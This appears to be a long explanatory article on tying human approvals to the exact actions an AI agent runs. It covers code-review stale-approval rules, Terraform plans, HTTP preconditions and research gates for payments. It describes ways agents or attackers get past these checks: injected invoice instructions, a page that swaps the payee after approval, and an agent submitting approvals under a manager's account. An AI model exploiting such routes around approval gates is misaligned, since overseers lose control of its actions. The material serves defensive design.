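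The European Union's eIDAS regulation covers signatures on any kind of data. Under Article 26, an advanced electronic signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory and capable of identifying them. The signatory must be able to create it, with a high level of confidence, under their sole control. It must also be linked to the signed data so that any later change is detectable. A signature over a digest can meet the last condition, and a key on the manager's phone helps with sole control. But Article 26 requires only that a change be detectable, while under the payment rule a change also cancels the approval. A signed refund policy could therefore be changed and still take effect if no program checked the signature. A plain click on "approve" falls short of Article 26 but can still count as evidence, because Article 25 bars a court from rejecting a signature solely because it is electronic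 or isn't of the highest grade.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) covers electronic records that the agency's regulations require, for example from drug makers. It requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means" (21 CFR 11.70). Cryptography can meet a stricter standard than this, but the section doesn't require hashing.

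Section 11.50 of the same rules requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Including the meaning is also useful in approval records for agent work, because a colleague who signs to confirm that they read the refund code hasn't necessarily agreed to release it.

### What a valid receipt does not establish

Schrock says that checking a receipt offline, without contacting any other system, does not establish current revocation status, global non-replay, comprehension, legality, safety or execution.

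If the company cancels the manager's key an hour after the payment, the receipt still passes an offline check, because it shows only that the key was valid at the time. "Global non-replay" means no other system has used the same approval. One payment service can refuse to accept the same approval twice, but the receipt can't show whether an unconnected service has accepted it too. As for execution, the receipt can record that a service used up the approval, but not that the money arrived.

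A receipt also doesn't prove who the approver was. It shows that a key registered to "finance-manager" signed the context, but whoever keeps the list of keys decides whose key is registered under that name. If the operator of the approval system controls the list, it can register its own key under the manager's name. Schrock therefore requires the company to sign the list itself or have a second party confirm each new entry.

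Whether the reviewer understood the action, and whether it was legal and safe, depends on facts outside the record. For example, if the manager approves the printing firm's duplicate invoice, the receipt still passes every check.

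## Which later changes make an approval stale

An approval tied to a commit identifier lapses after any edit, even a spelling correction in the commit message. Many review platforms therefore let a team keep some approvals after a change, so software has to determine which changes matter.

A user of Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service, filed a feature request titled *Option to Unapprove On Any New Commit, Regardless of the RescopeAnalyzer's Analysis*. The user proposed a menu with three settings: never cancel an approval, cancel it on meaningful changes, or cancel it on any change.

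Never cancelling an approval is the riskiest option, because commit B, which refunds €40 instead of €36, would merge under A's approval. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a recommendation from an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge, but it rates a missing cancellation rule as a low-severity problem. If any change cancels the approval, the software doesn't have to judge which changes matter, but people have to review harmless edits. Cancelling only on meaningful changes saves that work if the software can recognise them.

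### Merge bases, rebases and patch sets

Git's manual defines the merge base of two branches as their best common ancestor, which is usually the last commit they share. Suppose the agent started the refund branch from Monday's main version. That version is the merge base, and the diff in the pull request shows what the branch has changed since. If a colleague merges a new delivery form into the main version on Tuesday, the merge base doesn't change, because the refund branch doesn't contain the colleague's commit.

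A rebase reapplies the branch's edits on top of a newer main version, which creates new commits and moves the merge base to Tuesday's version. The rebase is clean if Git can do this without help. If the colleague changed the same lines as the agent, Git reports a conflict, and somebody has to decide what the combined code should be. Merging the main version into the refund branch also moves the merge base, but it adds a commit instead of rewriting the existing ones.

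In the review system Gerrit, a programmer normally corrects a change by uploading a new version of the same commit. Gerrit calls each uploaded version a patch set, so commit A would be patch set 1 and the version with tidier labels would be patch set 2.

### GitHub's optional rules

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes optional settings that let a repository's administrators require approval before a merge. That requirement alone doesn't tie an approval to a version, so a team that turns on nothing else could approve one version of the code and merge another.

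Another setting dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the diff at the moment of approval. If a later push changes the diff, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let approvals from Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, count toward the required number, and new commits cancel those approvals just as they cancel a person's.

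Administrators can instead require approval of the most recent push from someone other than the person who made it. Older approvals then remain valid. If two people have approved A and the agent pushes B, one of them can approve B without the other having to return. GitHub offers this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. It considers dismissal safer for teams that worry about someone slipping unapproved code into an approved pull request.

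In June 2023 GitHub extended its setting for dismissing stale approvals to cover cases where the merge base moves after the review. Such a move can change the diff even if the branch's latest commit stays the same, because the diff compares that commit with the merge base. GitHub usually keeps the approval if the move introduces no new changes.

The same update closed two other gaps. Previously, someone could create the merge commit on their own computer, add unreviewed changes to it and push it to a protected branch. GitHub now rejects a locally created merge commit unless its contents match those of the merge GitHub would generate. GitHub also used to add up approvals from separate pull requests if their branches pointed to the same commit and had the same target. An approval now counts only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it.

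### Gerrit's copy conditions

Gerrit reviewers vote on a change instead of simply approving it. On the Code-Review label, the votes run from -2, which blocks the change, to +2, which approves it. A separate label, Verified, usually records whether the code compiles and passes its tests. For each label, a project can set a copyCondition, a rule that determines which votes Gerrit copies to a new patch set. The rule can refer to the kind of change, and Gerrit's *Review Labels* defines six:

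| Change kind | What may differ from the previous patch set |
|---|---|
| NO_CHANGE | Only the commit identifier |
| NO_CODE_CHANGE | The commit message |
| TRIVIAL_REBASE | The parent commit, after a rebase without conflicts |
| TRIVIAL_REBASE_WITH_MESSAGE_UPDATE | The parent commit and the message |
| MERGE_FIRST_PARENT_UPDATE | For a merge commit, the version of the target branch it builds on |
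| REWORK | Anything |

By default, Code-Review votes survive a trivial rebase, while Verified votes survive a change to only the commit message. A clean rebase doesn't change the agent's edit, so the reviewer's opinion of it may still hold, but the tests ran on a different set of files. A new commit message can't affect the test results, but it may describe the change wrongly, so the reviewer has to look again.

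Gerrit can detect a trivial rebase by repeating it. Kempin's *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase*, the code change that introduced this feature, makes Gerrit apply the old commit to the new parent in a trial run. Gerrit copies the votes only if the trial produces no conflict and the resulting tree is identical to the one the programmer uploaded. The trees would differ if an agent changed €36 to €40 during the rebase, or if it removed the indentation before the refund line, a change that a default patch identifier would miss.

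A -2 stays in force across patch sets until the reviewer changes it, so the agent can't get rid of a rejection by uploading a new version. AIY Projects' *Migrate label configs to copy conditions* shows how a project writes this rule together with the usual exceptions for Code-Review:

```
copyCondition = changekind:NO_CHANGE OR changekind:TRIVIAL_REBASE OR is:MIN
```

Here "is:MIN" matches the lowest possible vote, -2. Projects can keep more votes than this. Akaros' settings change of the same name also keeps Code-Review votes when only the message changes. Upspin's version adds "is:MAX", so a +2 survives every later edit, even one that makes the code refund the wrong amount. OpenDev never copies Verified votes, which record test results.

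Gerrit can also keep votes if the new patch set changes the same files as the old one. That would be a poor rule for the refund change, since the €40 mistake would probably be in one of those files. When a new patch set outdates a vote, Gerrit flags the change for that reviewer's attention.

### Comparing the two diffs

By default, GitLab removes approvals from a merge request (its term for a pull request) when someone adds changes. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, GitLab checks whether the diff has changed by comparing the patch identifiers of the old and new versions. GitLab's *Feedback* says this comparison was fully released in version 16.7, and was introduced because approvals had been disappearing after rebases that did not change the diff.

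The comparison has the same weaknesses as patch identifiers. GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase* describes a customer who regularly merged the main version into open branches and sometimes lost the approvals. GitLab explained that the merge could move the surrounding code enough to change the identifier. Bitbucket users had the opposite problem. One complained under the feature request that a developer could push whitespace edits without losing an approval. Atlassian added a switch to turn off the comparison, but at first it applied only to a whole server.

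Git's range-diff command compares the diffs themselves, line by line, and its manual describes the output as a "diff of diffs". The command pairs old commits with new ones so that the total difference between their patches is as small as possible, then shows how the two patches in each pair differ. Commits without a partner appear as added or removed.

Suppose the shop's code originally had the line `refund = price`. Commit A changed it to subtract the discount. Meanwhile, a colleague changed the same line in the main version so that refunds include shipping. The rebase produces a conflict, and the agent resolves it. For that line, range-diff would show:

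```
--refund = price
-+refund = price * (1 - discount)
+-refund = price + shipping
++refund = (price + shipping) * (1 - discount)
```

The left-hand sign shows which diff a line belongs to, minus for the old one and plus for the new one. The right-hand sign shows whether that diff removes or adds the line. In the last line, the agent has mistakenly applied the discount to the shipping as well, so a customer who paid €36 for the jacket and €5 for shipping would get back €40.50 instead of €41. Nobody approved this combination, because the reviewer approved only the discount and the colleague's reviewer approved only the shipping.

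Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024), an add-on for GitHub, runs Git's `range-diff` after each push and cancels approvals only if the diff has changed. This is fragile because Git's developers intend the command's output for people and may change its format at any time. A team that has a program read this output should retest the program whenever it upgrades Git.

### Four edits to the refund change

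The table shows what happens to an approval of commit A after each of four edits, with GitHub's dismissal setting turned on and GitLab and Gerrit on their default settings.

| Later edit | GitHub approval | GitLab approval | Gerrit Code-Review +2 | Gerrit Verified +1 | What range-diff shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects the commit message | stays | stays | lapses | stays | The new wording |
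| The agent rebases cleanly onto Tuesday's main version | lapses if the new merge base brings in changes | usually stays | stays | lapses | Usually nothing |
| The agent rebases and resolves a conflict | lapses | lapses | lapses | lapses | How the edit changed |
| The agent adds a one-line fix | lapses | lapses | lapses | lapses | The extra line or commit |

A -2 vote in Gerrit would remain in place after all four. All three systems cancel approvals when the agent writes new code, whether in a fix or while resolving a conflict. They differ on the clean rebase, which is also the hardest case to judge.

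### How a clean rebase can still break the code

Git merges text without checking what the code does. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) divides conflicts between edits into three layers. In a textual conflict, Git can't combine the edits and stops. In a build conflict, Git combines them, but the program either doesn't compile or fails an automatic check of the code. In a semantic conflict, the program builds, but the two edits rest on contradictory assumptions.

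Semantic conflicts often arise when one developer changes a value that another developer's code relies on, as *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) explains. If a colleague has redefined "price" to include the discount, commit A subtracts the discount a second time, and the jacket's refund falls from €36 to €32.40. The two edits can be in different files, in which case Git reports no conflict and the diff of the refund change is still identical to the one the reviewer approved.

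Kempin acknowledged this risk when proposing that Gerrit keep votes after a trivial rebase. An author could, for example, reverse the order of two commits so that the code uses a function before declaring it. Kempin accepted the risk, arguing that automated tools can't catch everything.

Cancelling approvals after a rebase offers less protection than it seems to. The same fault can appear without a rebase, because merging the refund branch also combines it with the redefined "price". The merge base doesn't move before that merge, so nothing triggers GitHub to cancel the approval. Reviewing the refund diff again wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the diff doesn't include the colleague's edit.

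Testing the combined code is more likely to help. GitHub's "strict" required checks require a branch to include the latest version of the main branch before it can merge. "Loose" checks allow the branch to be out of date, so a test that passed before the merge may fail afterwards. With strict checks, a test that checks for €36 would catch the €32.40 refund. Without such a test, somebody has to notice that both changes involve the price.

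### What repeated review costs

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a startup that builds its product largely with coding agents and has turned on GitHub's dismissal setting. Its merge script updates each approved pull request with the latest main version before merging it. In one typical case, the script updated a 922-line pull request this way, an engineer's account approved the resulting version, the required check passed, and the technical lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later.

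GitHub's record of such a merge doesn't show who decided to approve it. Between 28 September and 16 October 2026, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. A dismissal creates little extra work when a script can renew the approval, but the renewal doesn't show that a person looked at the change.

Merging one pull request can force reviewers to approve others again. Suppose ten approved pull requests are waiting, the team uses strict checks, and every update from the main version cancels the approval. After the first merge, the other nine are out of date. If the team updates each branch only when its turn comes, reviewers have to give nine more approvals. If it updates every waiting branch after each merge and reviewers reapprove each time, they give 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 more approvals. GitHub's merge queue avoids these updates by testing each pull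 request together with the latest main version and the requests ahead of it in the queue.

Approvals can also lapse when nobody has touched the branch. Bazarova, in *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my Pipeline?*, gives an example from Gearset, a company that makes release software. A team branches two features from main but merges them first into a test branch that lacks main's two latest commits. Each feature's pull request therefore contains those two commits as well as the feature's own. Merging one feature brings the two commits into the test branch, so the other feature's merge base moves forward, its diff shrinks, and GitHub dismisses its approval. Bazarova recommends bringing the test branch up to date before anyone starts approving.

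People who don't know about merge bases find this confusing. In *Can not merge pull requests after approval*, a discussion among GitHub users, one user reported that approvals were dismissed more than half an hour after the last commit on the branch. Another got a stuck change merged by pushing the same commit under a new branch name. When people start looking for ways around a rule, the rule is probably cancelling too many approvals.

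Chains of dependent changes make the problem worse. Agents can produce a large feature as a stack, a series of pull requests in which each builds on the one below. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* requires a linear history between the branches, so a change near the bottom forces a rebase of everything above it. Kempin wanted Gerrit to keep votes partly so that an author could make a small edit in the middle of a series without losing the approvals on later changes. A GitLab user asked for something similar in *Add support to keep approvals in a stacked Merge Request*.

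One reply to these complaints is that a second review can be much shorter than the first. A reviewer who has already read A can use range-diff to see only what has changed since. GitLab can also limit who has to review again by removing approvals only from the code owners (the people responsible for particular files) whose files changed. If a commit changes the refund code but not the delivery form, the form's owner has nothing new to review. This assumes that the files don't affect one another, but the redefined "price" shows that they sometimes do.

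After the open-source project Uyuni turned on dismissal of stale approvals, its maintainers asked contributors to finish all their edits before requesting another review from the same person, according to Uyuni's *New behavior affecting PR review approvals*. An agent that answers each comment with a separate commit would do better to finish all its fixes and then request review once.

Another reply is to agree on the follow-up in advance. Suppose the reviewer accepts the refund calculation but wants the label "total" changed to "refund". If the label can wait, the team can merge A now and rename it in a separate pull request. If it can't, the reviewer could approve A together with that exact edit. The software would itself apply the edit to A, compute the resulting tree identifier, and accept only a commit with that tree. This is essentially how Gerrit recognises a trivial rebase. Approving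 the edit in advance wouldn't work for a request such as "make the labels clearer", because the agent would choose the wording and the reviewer would have to look at the result.

### Evidence that arrives after approval

The reasons for approving a commit can change even if the commit doesn't. Suppose an overnight test of commit A fails an hour after the reviewer approved it. A rule that dismisses approvals only after edits would leave this one in place. If the test is a required check, GitHub blocks the merge. Otherwise, someone has to withdraw the approval by hand. GitHub allows this, as described in *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests*, and a Gerrit reviewer can change a +2 to a -2.

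These remedies work only before the merge. At Manji's startup, a test that checks which database rows each user may read runs only after the merge. If it fails, changing the approval won't remove the code, so the team has to undo the merge or fix the fault in a new change. Gerrit doesn't let reviewers lower their votes after a change is merged, to avoid implying that they can change the past. A problem found after the merge therefore belongs in a separate, dated record next to the original approval.

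The finance manager might approve the €4,800 payment at two o'clock, and at three a colleague might record in the register of paid invoices that the company paid the same invoice last week. The amount and account still match the approval, so the company needs a way to withdraw approvals before the money leaves. It also needs a list of events that should trigger a withdrawal, such as a match in the register or a supplier reporting a stolen password. If the approval records contain digests of the evidence, the company can also search for every approval that relied on an invoice it now knows is false.

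Evidence can become too old to trust even if it hasn't changed. Gait's *Approval Runbook (Epic A4.3)* describes software that controls agents' tool calls and lets a company set a maximum age for the background information behind a request. If the information is older than that, the software blocks the request, and the operator must not approve it until someone has corrected the information.

### How long an approval should last

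An expiry time limits the damage from changes that nobody notices. The approval records in UT Austin's lecture and Schrock's draft expire after 15 minutes. Gait defaults to one hour and recommends 15 to 30 minutes for high-risk operations.

Cairnloop, a software library that holds agents' tool calls for approval, lets a request wait up to 48 hours for an answer by default. Once a person approves the request, the library queues the action and the limit no longer applies. A manager could approve a two-day-old payment request, and the approval would be new even though the information on the screen was two days old. A company using such a system needs one limit for waiting requests and another for approvals already given.

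How long an approval should last also depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied this in *Approved Too Late*, using five simulated computer systems that adjust themselves while running. They checked each action a system proposed against a fixed rule, then checked it again later in the simulation. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of actions in a system that assigns jobs to servers and for 48.4% in a network of sensors. The sensor network's rate was already near 48% after one step, so a somewhat shorter expiry would hardly have helped. In an online marketplace, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

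These percentages include actions that became acceptable as well as ones that became unacceptable. Among actions that were acceptable when first checked, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become unacceptable eight steps later. The researchers then tried giving each approval its own time limit:

time limit = min(longest allowed, margin ÷ recent change per step)

The margin is how far the system is from breaking the rule. The recent change is a moving average that gives a weight of 0.1 to the latest step and 0.9 to the previous average. Suppose the shop's account must hold at least €5,000 after the printing firm's payment. If it would hold €7,000, the margin is €2,000. If the balance has been moving by about €500 an hour, the approval would last four hours. At €1,000 an hour, it would last two.

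With this time limit, the share of approvals that had gone bad by the time they were used fell to between 0% and 1.8%. A rule can also lower that share by blocking more actions, including good ones. Shraga and colleagues checked for this in the sensor network, where performance was as good as with no time limit. They tested automated approvals in simulators, not human decisions, and a step may represent different amounts of time in different simulators.

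The formula assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so it doesn't predict a sudden €3,000 withdrawal, which could make the payment unacceptable before the four hours are up. It also works only for a quantity with a known limit, such as an account balance. Whether a colleague has already paid the invoice is a yes-or-no fact with no margin to measure, so the company has to check the register again.

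## Checking the approval again when the action runs

The finance manager approves the €4,800 payment at two o'clock, but the company sends its payments at four. By then somebody may have changed the payment, settled the invoice another way or already used the approval. So the system has to check again just before it sends the money, and must not pay if it can't complete the checks.

### From the pause to the receipt

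The procedure below expands a shorter one from UT Austin's lecture. "Require" means that the program stops if the condition is false.

```
pause the agent                                      # 1
save the payment and its preconditions as S          # 2
show S to the manager; save the answer and digest(S) # 3
if the answer is no: stop

# at four o'clock
claim S, so that no other process can run it         # 4
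require digest(S) == approved digest                 # 5
require the approval has not expired and
        the invoice is not in the paid register      # 6
require the approval is unused; mark it as used      # 7
pay exactly what S contains                          # 8
save a receipt with the bank's answer                # 9
```

Preconditions are facts that must still be true when the action runs. They are part of S, so the manager approves them along with the payment.

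| Step | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Pause | The agent pays before the manager answers |
| 2. Save the payment | The agent rewrites the payment during the review, or a restart loses it |
| 3. Save the decision | Nobody can find out later who approved what |
| 4. Claim it | Two processes resume the same payment and interfere with each other |
| 5. Recompute the digest | The company pays a version that somebody edited after the approval |
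| 6. Check the preconditions | The payment is unchanged, but a colleague has already paid the invoice |
| 7. Mark the approval as used | A retry pays the printing firm twice |
| 8. Pay what S contains | The agent supplies a different account at the last moment |
| 9. Save a receipt | The company can't match the approval to the money that left |

The software has to mark the approval as used before it makes the payment. If it paid first and then crashed, the approval would still look unused after a restart, and the company would pay again. In the order shown, a crash can leave a used approval and no payment, which is inconvenient, but somebody can look into it before any more money moves.

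A system fails closed if it refuses to act when it can't verify or record the approval. If the database is down at step 3 or step 7, the payment waits. UT Austin adds that a program must never treat an unavailable operator as permission. When the program blocks an action, it should report the reason and the current state, and prepare a new version for review without running it.

### Running the stored version

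When the manager says yes, the system can run the payment it saved or let the agent submit the payment again. Running the saved payment is safer.

A language model may write the same call slightly differently the second time, and an attacker who has hidden an instruction in an invoice gets another chance to change the account. Comparing digests catches a difference only if the digest covers the changed field. It also blocks harmless rewording, which the manager then has to review.

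*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this principle in a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and the services it uses. While the request is pending, the agent has only an identifier for it. After the user approves, the agent sends the identifier back and the gateway runs the call it stored. If the agent sends new details with a different digest, the gateway runs nothing. In 27,108 scripted trials, the gateway stopped attempts to substitute an action or reuse an approval, while approvals that weren't tied to an action let them through every time.

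Kodathala and colleagues also audited existing agent software. In four of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

A stored payment still needs the digest check, because someone with database access could edit the payment. If that person could edit the approval record too, only a signature would reveal the change.

### Terraform's stale plans

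An unchanged payment can become wrong because something else has changed. Terraform, HashiCorp's program for creating, changing and deleting cloud servers and databases, has a built-in check for one version of this problem. Teams describe what they want in configuration files, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of what it manages.

Terraform compares the configuration with the state and produces a plan listing the changes it would make. A team can save the plan to a file, review it and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform then makes only the changes in that plan, even if it runs on a different machine. The file includes the configuration, the input values and the state from before the plan.

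Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when it receives a saved plan because, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains, passing the plan file counts as the approval. The team's own software therefore has to check that the file is the one somebody reviewed. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends letting only one plan wait for approval at a time, which avoids applying a later plan by mistake.

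Suppose an agent creates a Terraform plan to add a second server for the web shop. While the plan waits for approval, a colleague uses Terraform to replace the first server. The agent's plan is based on a state that no longer exists, so Terraform won't apply it.

Terraform detects a stale plan by comparing two values, according to an answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Each saved version of the state has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same across versions, and a serial, a number that rises with each new version. The plan file stores both. When somebody applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and requires both values to match exactly. HashiCorp's hosted service discards a saved plan as soon as the state changes, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

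The check can be too strict. The user who started the forum thread had two processes that shared a configuration. Applying the first one's plan did not change the infrastructure, but it still made the second one's plan stale. Each such refusal requires a new plan and another review.

It can also be too lenient, because the serial tracks only Terraform's own record. If somebody resizes a server on the cloud provider's website, the serial stays the same and Terraform doesn't treat the plan as stale. HashiCorp advises teams to prevent changes outside their automated process.

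The protection is lost if someone reviews one plan and Terraform then makes another. HashiCorp's hosted service offers "speculative" plans that people can read but Terraform can't apply. A later run has to calculate a new plan, and HashiCorp warns that this run may include changes nobody had a chance to review.

If a team turns off Terraform's prompts and supplies neither a saved plan nor an explicit instruction to skip approval, Terraform treats approval as denied and the operation fails.

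### If-Match on the web

Programs that communicate over the web can ask the receiving server to check a precondition. HTTP, the protocol they use, lets a server label each version of a record with an entity tag, or ETag. Suppose the agent wants to correct the printing firm's postal address in the supplier list. It read the version labelled "v7", and a person approved the correction. The request would begin like this:

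```
PUT /suppliers/printing-firm
If-Match: "v7"
```

A PUT request replaces the whole record. If a colleague has updated the firm's bank account in the meantime, the current version is "v8". Without the If-Match line, the server would save the new address and restore the old account number. This is the "lost update" problem described in the 2014 internet standard on conditional requests, edited by Fielding. The If-Match line makes the server compare the tags first. Because they differ, the server leaves the record unchanged and returns "412 Precondition Failed".

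RFC 9110, which replaced the 2014 standard, requires a strict comparison for If-Match because the sender wants any change to the data to block the request. *Re: ETags, If-Match and database versions*, a message on a standards mailing list, quotes the rule.

http.dev's *if match*, a reference page for programmers, recommends that a program respond to a 412 by fetching the current record, making its change again and resubmitting with the new tag. That works for ordinary edits. If a person approved the edit to "v7", however, an automatic retry would apply their approval to a record they haven't seen. The program should send the new version back for review first.

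With a related header, `If-None-Match: *`, the server creates a record only if none exists at that address. The company could store each payment at an address made from the supplier's name and the invoice number. The second payment for the printing firm's invoice would then fail, even if the manager had approved it by mistake.

These headers protect a record only if the server supports them. RFC 9110 requires a server to evaluate If-Match before it acts, but Thomson (2025) agreed on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this applies only to servers that choose to handle the header. A server that ignores it would make the change anyway. The company can test whether a server supports If-Match by sending an old tag and checking that it gets a 412.

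### Two defects in a TYPO3 extension

An extension for TYPO3, a system for managing websites, runs AI agents and pauses them for a person's approval. The person approves a "turn", the set of tool calls the agent is waiting to make. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record dated 9 August, describes two defects in how the extension handled these approvals.

The first defect was that when the software failed to save an operator's approval of a turn, it logged a warning and ran the turn anyway. An agent could therefore make a destructive change without any record of who had allowed it. The developers had already made a run fail if the software couldn't record a step that changed something, but they hadn't applied the same rule to approvals.

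The second defect was that operators could approve a turn without a digest. The extension's inbox compared the turn's current digest with the one the operator had reviewed, but the Tool Playground accepted only the run's identifier and a yes or no. It could therefore approve a turn that it had never displayed.

Even the inbox compared the digests too early, before the request had claimed the run. Suppose two operators have the same turn open and both click "approve". The software checks both digests, and both match. The first request then claims the run, and the agent makes its calls, continues, and pauses again with different calls. When the second request claims the run, the software executes those new calls, which the second operator has never seen.

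The developers moved the comparison into the shared code that resumes a run, so both routes use it. That code now claims the run, loads its current state and then compares the digests. It rejects a decision if the digest is missing or wrong. Both routes use the same code to compute the digest, which covers only the pending calls. Including the conversation would have made every digest stale, because it grows each round.

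If the software can't save the approval, a second new check stops any turn that could make changes. The software assumes that a tool it doesn't recognise could make changes. After a refusal, the run normally goes back to waiting, so the operator can review the current turn and decide again. If the software can't return the run to waiting, it ends the run, because a run marked as active with nothing working on it would disappear from the inbox.

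The developers also had to handle saved data that the software can't read. If the software finds the damage before claiming the run, it leaves the data unchanged for an operator to inspect and repair. If it finds the damage afterwards, it ends the run.

Some cases still don't fail closed. If the software can't save the approval of a turn that only reads data, it logs the problem and continues. TYPO3's rationale is that such a turn changes nothing and that a logging fault shouldn't hold up a harmless run. But an agent that reads customer records can expose them, and the company then wouldn't know who approved the turn.

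A rejection also takes effect if the software can't save it, as long as its digest matches. This exception is easier to defend, because refusing the rejection would leave the dangerous calls pending, and somebody else could approve them. The company still loses the record of who rejected them.

### ZeroGate's signed pass

*ZeroGate* combines the final checks in one program, the gate. Before an action with a signed, single-use pass runs, trusted software reconstructs the action from the request it is about to send and hashes the content again instead of copying the hash from the pass. The gate checks the signature, the action, the expiry and its stored policy version.

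The gate then marks the pass as used and saves a receipt in a single database transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. The gate releases the request only after the transaction succeeds. If the database reports an error, the gate refuses the request, even though the pass may already be marked as used.

In a test on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the system used these passes to write 4,800 small files. All the writes succeeded, and the downloaded files matched the approved content. When eight processes tried to use the same pass at once, the gate admitted one. In another test, eight processes had different passes but shared a limit of three uses, and the gate admitted three. It also refused changed content, an expired pass and an invalid signature.

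These race and fault tests each ran only once, so they don't measure how often the gate would fail. An automatic rule issued the passes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have approved the right files.

An earlier version of the gate had a flaw similar to the one in TYPO3's inbox. It read the clock before waiting for its turn to write to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. The corrected version reads the clock after the wait.

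Preparing a pass early makes the last step faster. With 32 workers, 95% of requests cleared the gate within 9.8 milliseconds if their pass was ready, compared with 334 milliseconds if the worker had to get one first. But the whole process took longer, averaging about 2 seconds instead of 0.5, because each prepared action waited for the rest of its batch. Preparing a pass early therefore saves time mainly when the action has to wait anyway, such as a payment due at four o'clock.

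### Comparing the payee as the request leaves

The check-to-use gap takes another form for browser agents, because a web page can change itself. A page might show "Alice" as the payee until the user approves, then replace her account with an attacker's as the browser submits the form.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence in which the browser shows the user a card with the payee and amount, taken from the form itself rather than from the page's labels or the agent's description. When the user approves, the browser stores these values and then compares them with the payee and amount in the outgoing request. If either has changed, the browser stops the request and shows the card again.

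Tests of the design used five AI models, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. With no approval step, 78% of attacks succeeded. An ordinary confirmation that took its wording from the page's own button reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without an approval step.

The approver in these tests was a program that, with the card, rejected every action marked as high risk, so the 0% result assumes a reviewer who never overlooks a warning. The attack that changes the payee after approval is better evidence for the final comparison. Even a perfectly careful person would have approved that payment, because the card showed the right payee at the time. The browser detected the change when it sent the request. Irshad and colleagues leave a systematic test with changing pages to future work.

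The comparison also covers less than a digest of the whole payment, so it could miss a change to the payment reference, for example. It ignores differences in how amounts are written, which needs care because a program that kept only the digits would treat €48.00 and €4,800 as equal.

### Actions that stop halfway

The gate can record that it released a payment, but the bank makes the payment, so if the software crashes after marking the approval as used and before contacting the bank, no money moves. *ZeroGate* tested this by killing the process at that point. The gate rejected a second attempt to use the pass, as intended. The test program then recovered the saved request and delivered it within the pass's five-minute lifetime. The design doesn't include a service that does this automatically, or a procedure for recovering after the pass expires.

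A lost reply is harder to deal with. If the bank sends the money but its confirmation never arrives, the company doesn't know whether to try again. Repeating a file write was safe in ZeroGate's experiment because the storage service wouldn't overwrite an existing file and the software checked the file's contents. Repeating a payment is safe only if the bank can recognise it as a repeat, for example from a request number that the company sends both times. Otherwise somebody has to ask the bank whether the first payment went through before trying again.

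One approval can also cover several changes, and some may succeed before another fails. A user writes in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* that a plan failed while Terraform was applying it, and that Terraform then reported the plan as stale. The plan no longer described the right starting point. The team needs a new plan for the remaining changes, and somebody has to approve it.

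### Effects that nobody can undo

Before Terraform deletes everything it manages for a project, it displays the warning "There is no undo", as HashiCorp's tutorial shows.

Some effects also remain after their cause is fixed. If the web shop merges commit B and discovers the mistake a week later, it can restore the old refund code in minutes, but the extra €4 is already in each customer's account. The receipts only show which customers the shop overpaid. The shop also can't recall an email that gave customers the wrong price list; it can only send a correction.

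### Actions that never reach the gate

An approval system checks only the actions that pass through it. UT Austin gives the example of a program that sends grades directly to a university's course system. A coding agent's permission prompts don't appear when this happens, because the program's request isn't one of the agent's tool calls. *ZeroGate* lists other routes for actions that a company has to cover, including retries, background jobs, shell commands and a second set of login details.

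In ZeroGate's research version, the storage service accepts the gate's receipt from anyone who holds the access credential, without verifying it with the gate, so a dishonest holder could skip the gate and forge a receipt. A pass is also limited to one use only if all gates share a database. If a company ran two gates with separate copies, the same pass would work once at each.

*ZeroGate* recommends looking for ways around the gate by trying to reach the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, and then switching off the gate to check that nothing gets through. For the printing firm's payment, only the payment service should hold the bank credentials. If the agent has them too, it can send the €4,800 without asking the manager.

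## How often reviewers miss defects, and how confident they are

Even if all of these safeguards work and the company pays exactly what the finance manager approved, the payment can still be wrong because the manager misjudged it. A reviewer can err by approving a faulty candidate or rejecting a sound one. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly among programmers and doctors, and some also asked people how sure they were.

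### Six jobs with a coding agent

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which included the refund task, focused on silent defects. These are faults that pass the available checks and give no visible warning. Of the 36 participants, six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

Each participant did six short tasks. In each, they asked the agent to write a single function, and the agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the work only after it passed hidden automated checks.

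The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's first attempt. Two of the six jobs started with correct code and two with a silent defect. In the other two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The jobs came in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round, and the order varied between participants. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done.

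Participants readily spotted the visible failures. With silent defects, they left the fault in place in 43 of 71 usable results (61%).

| Job | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
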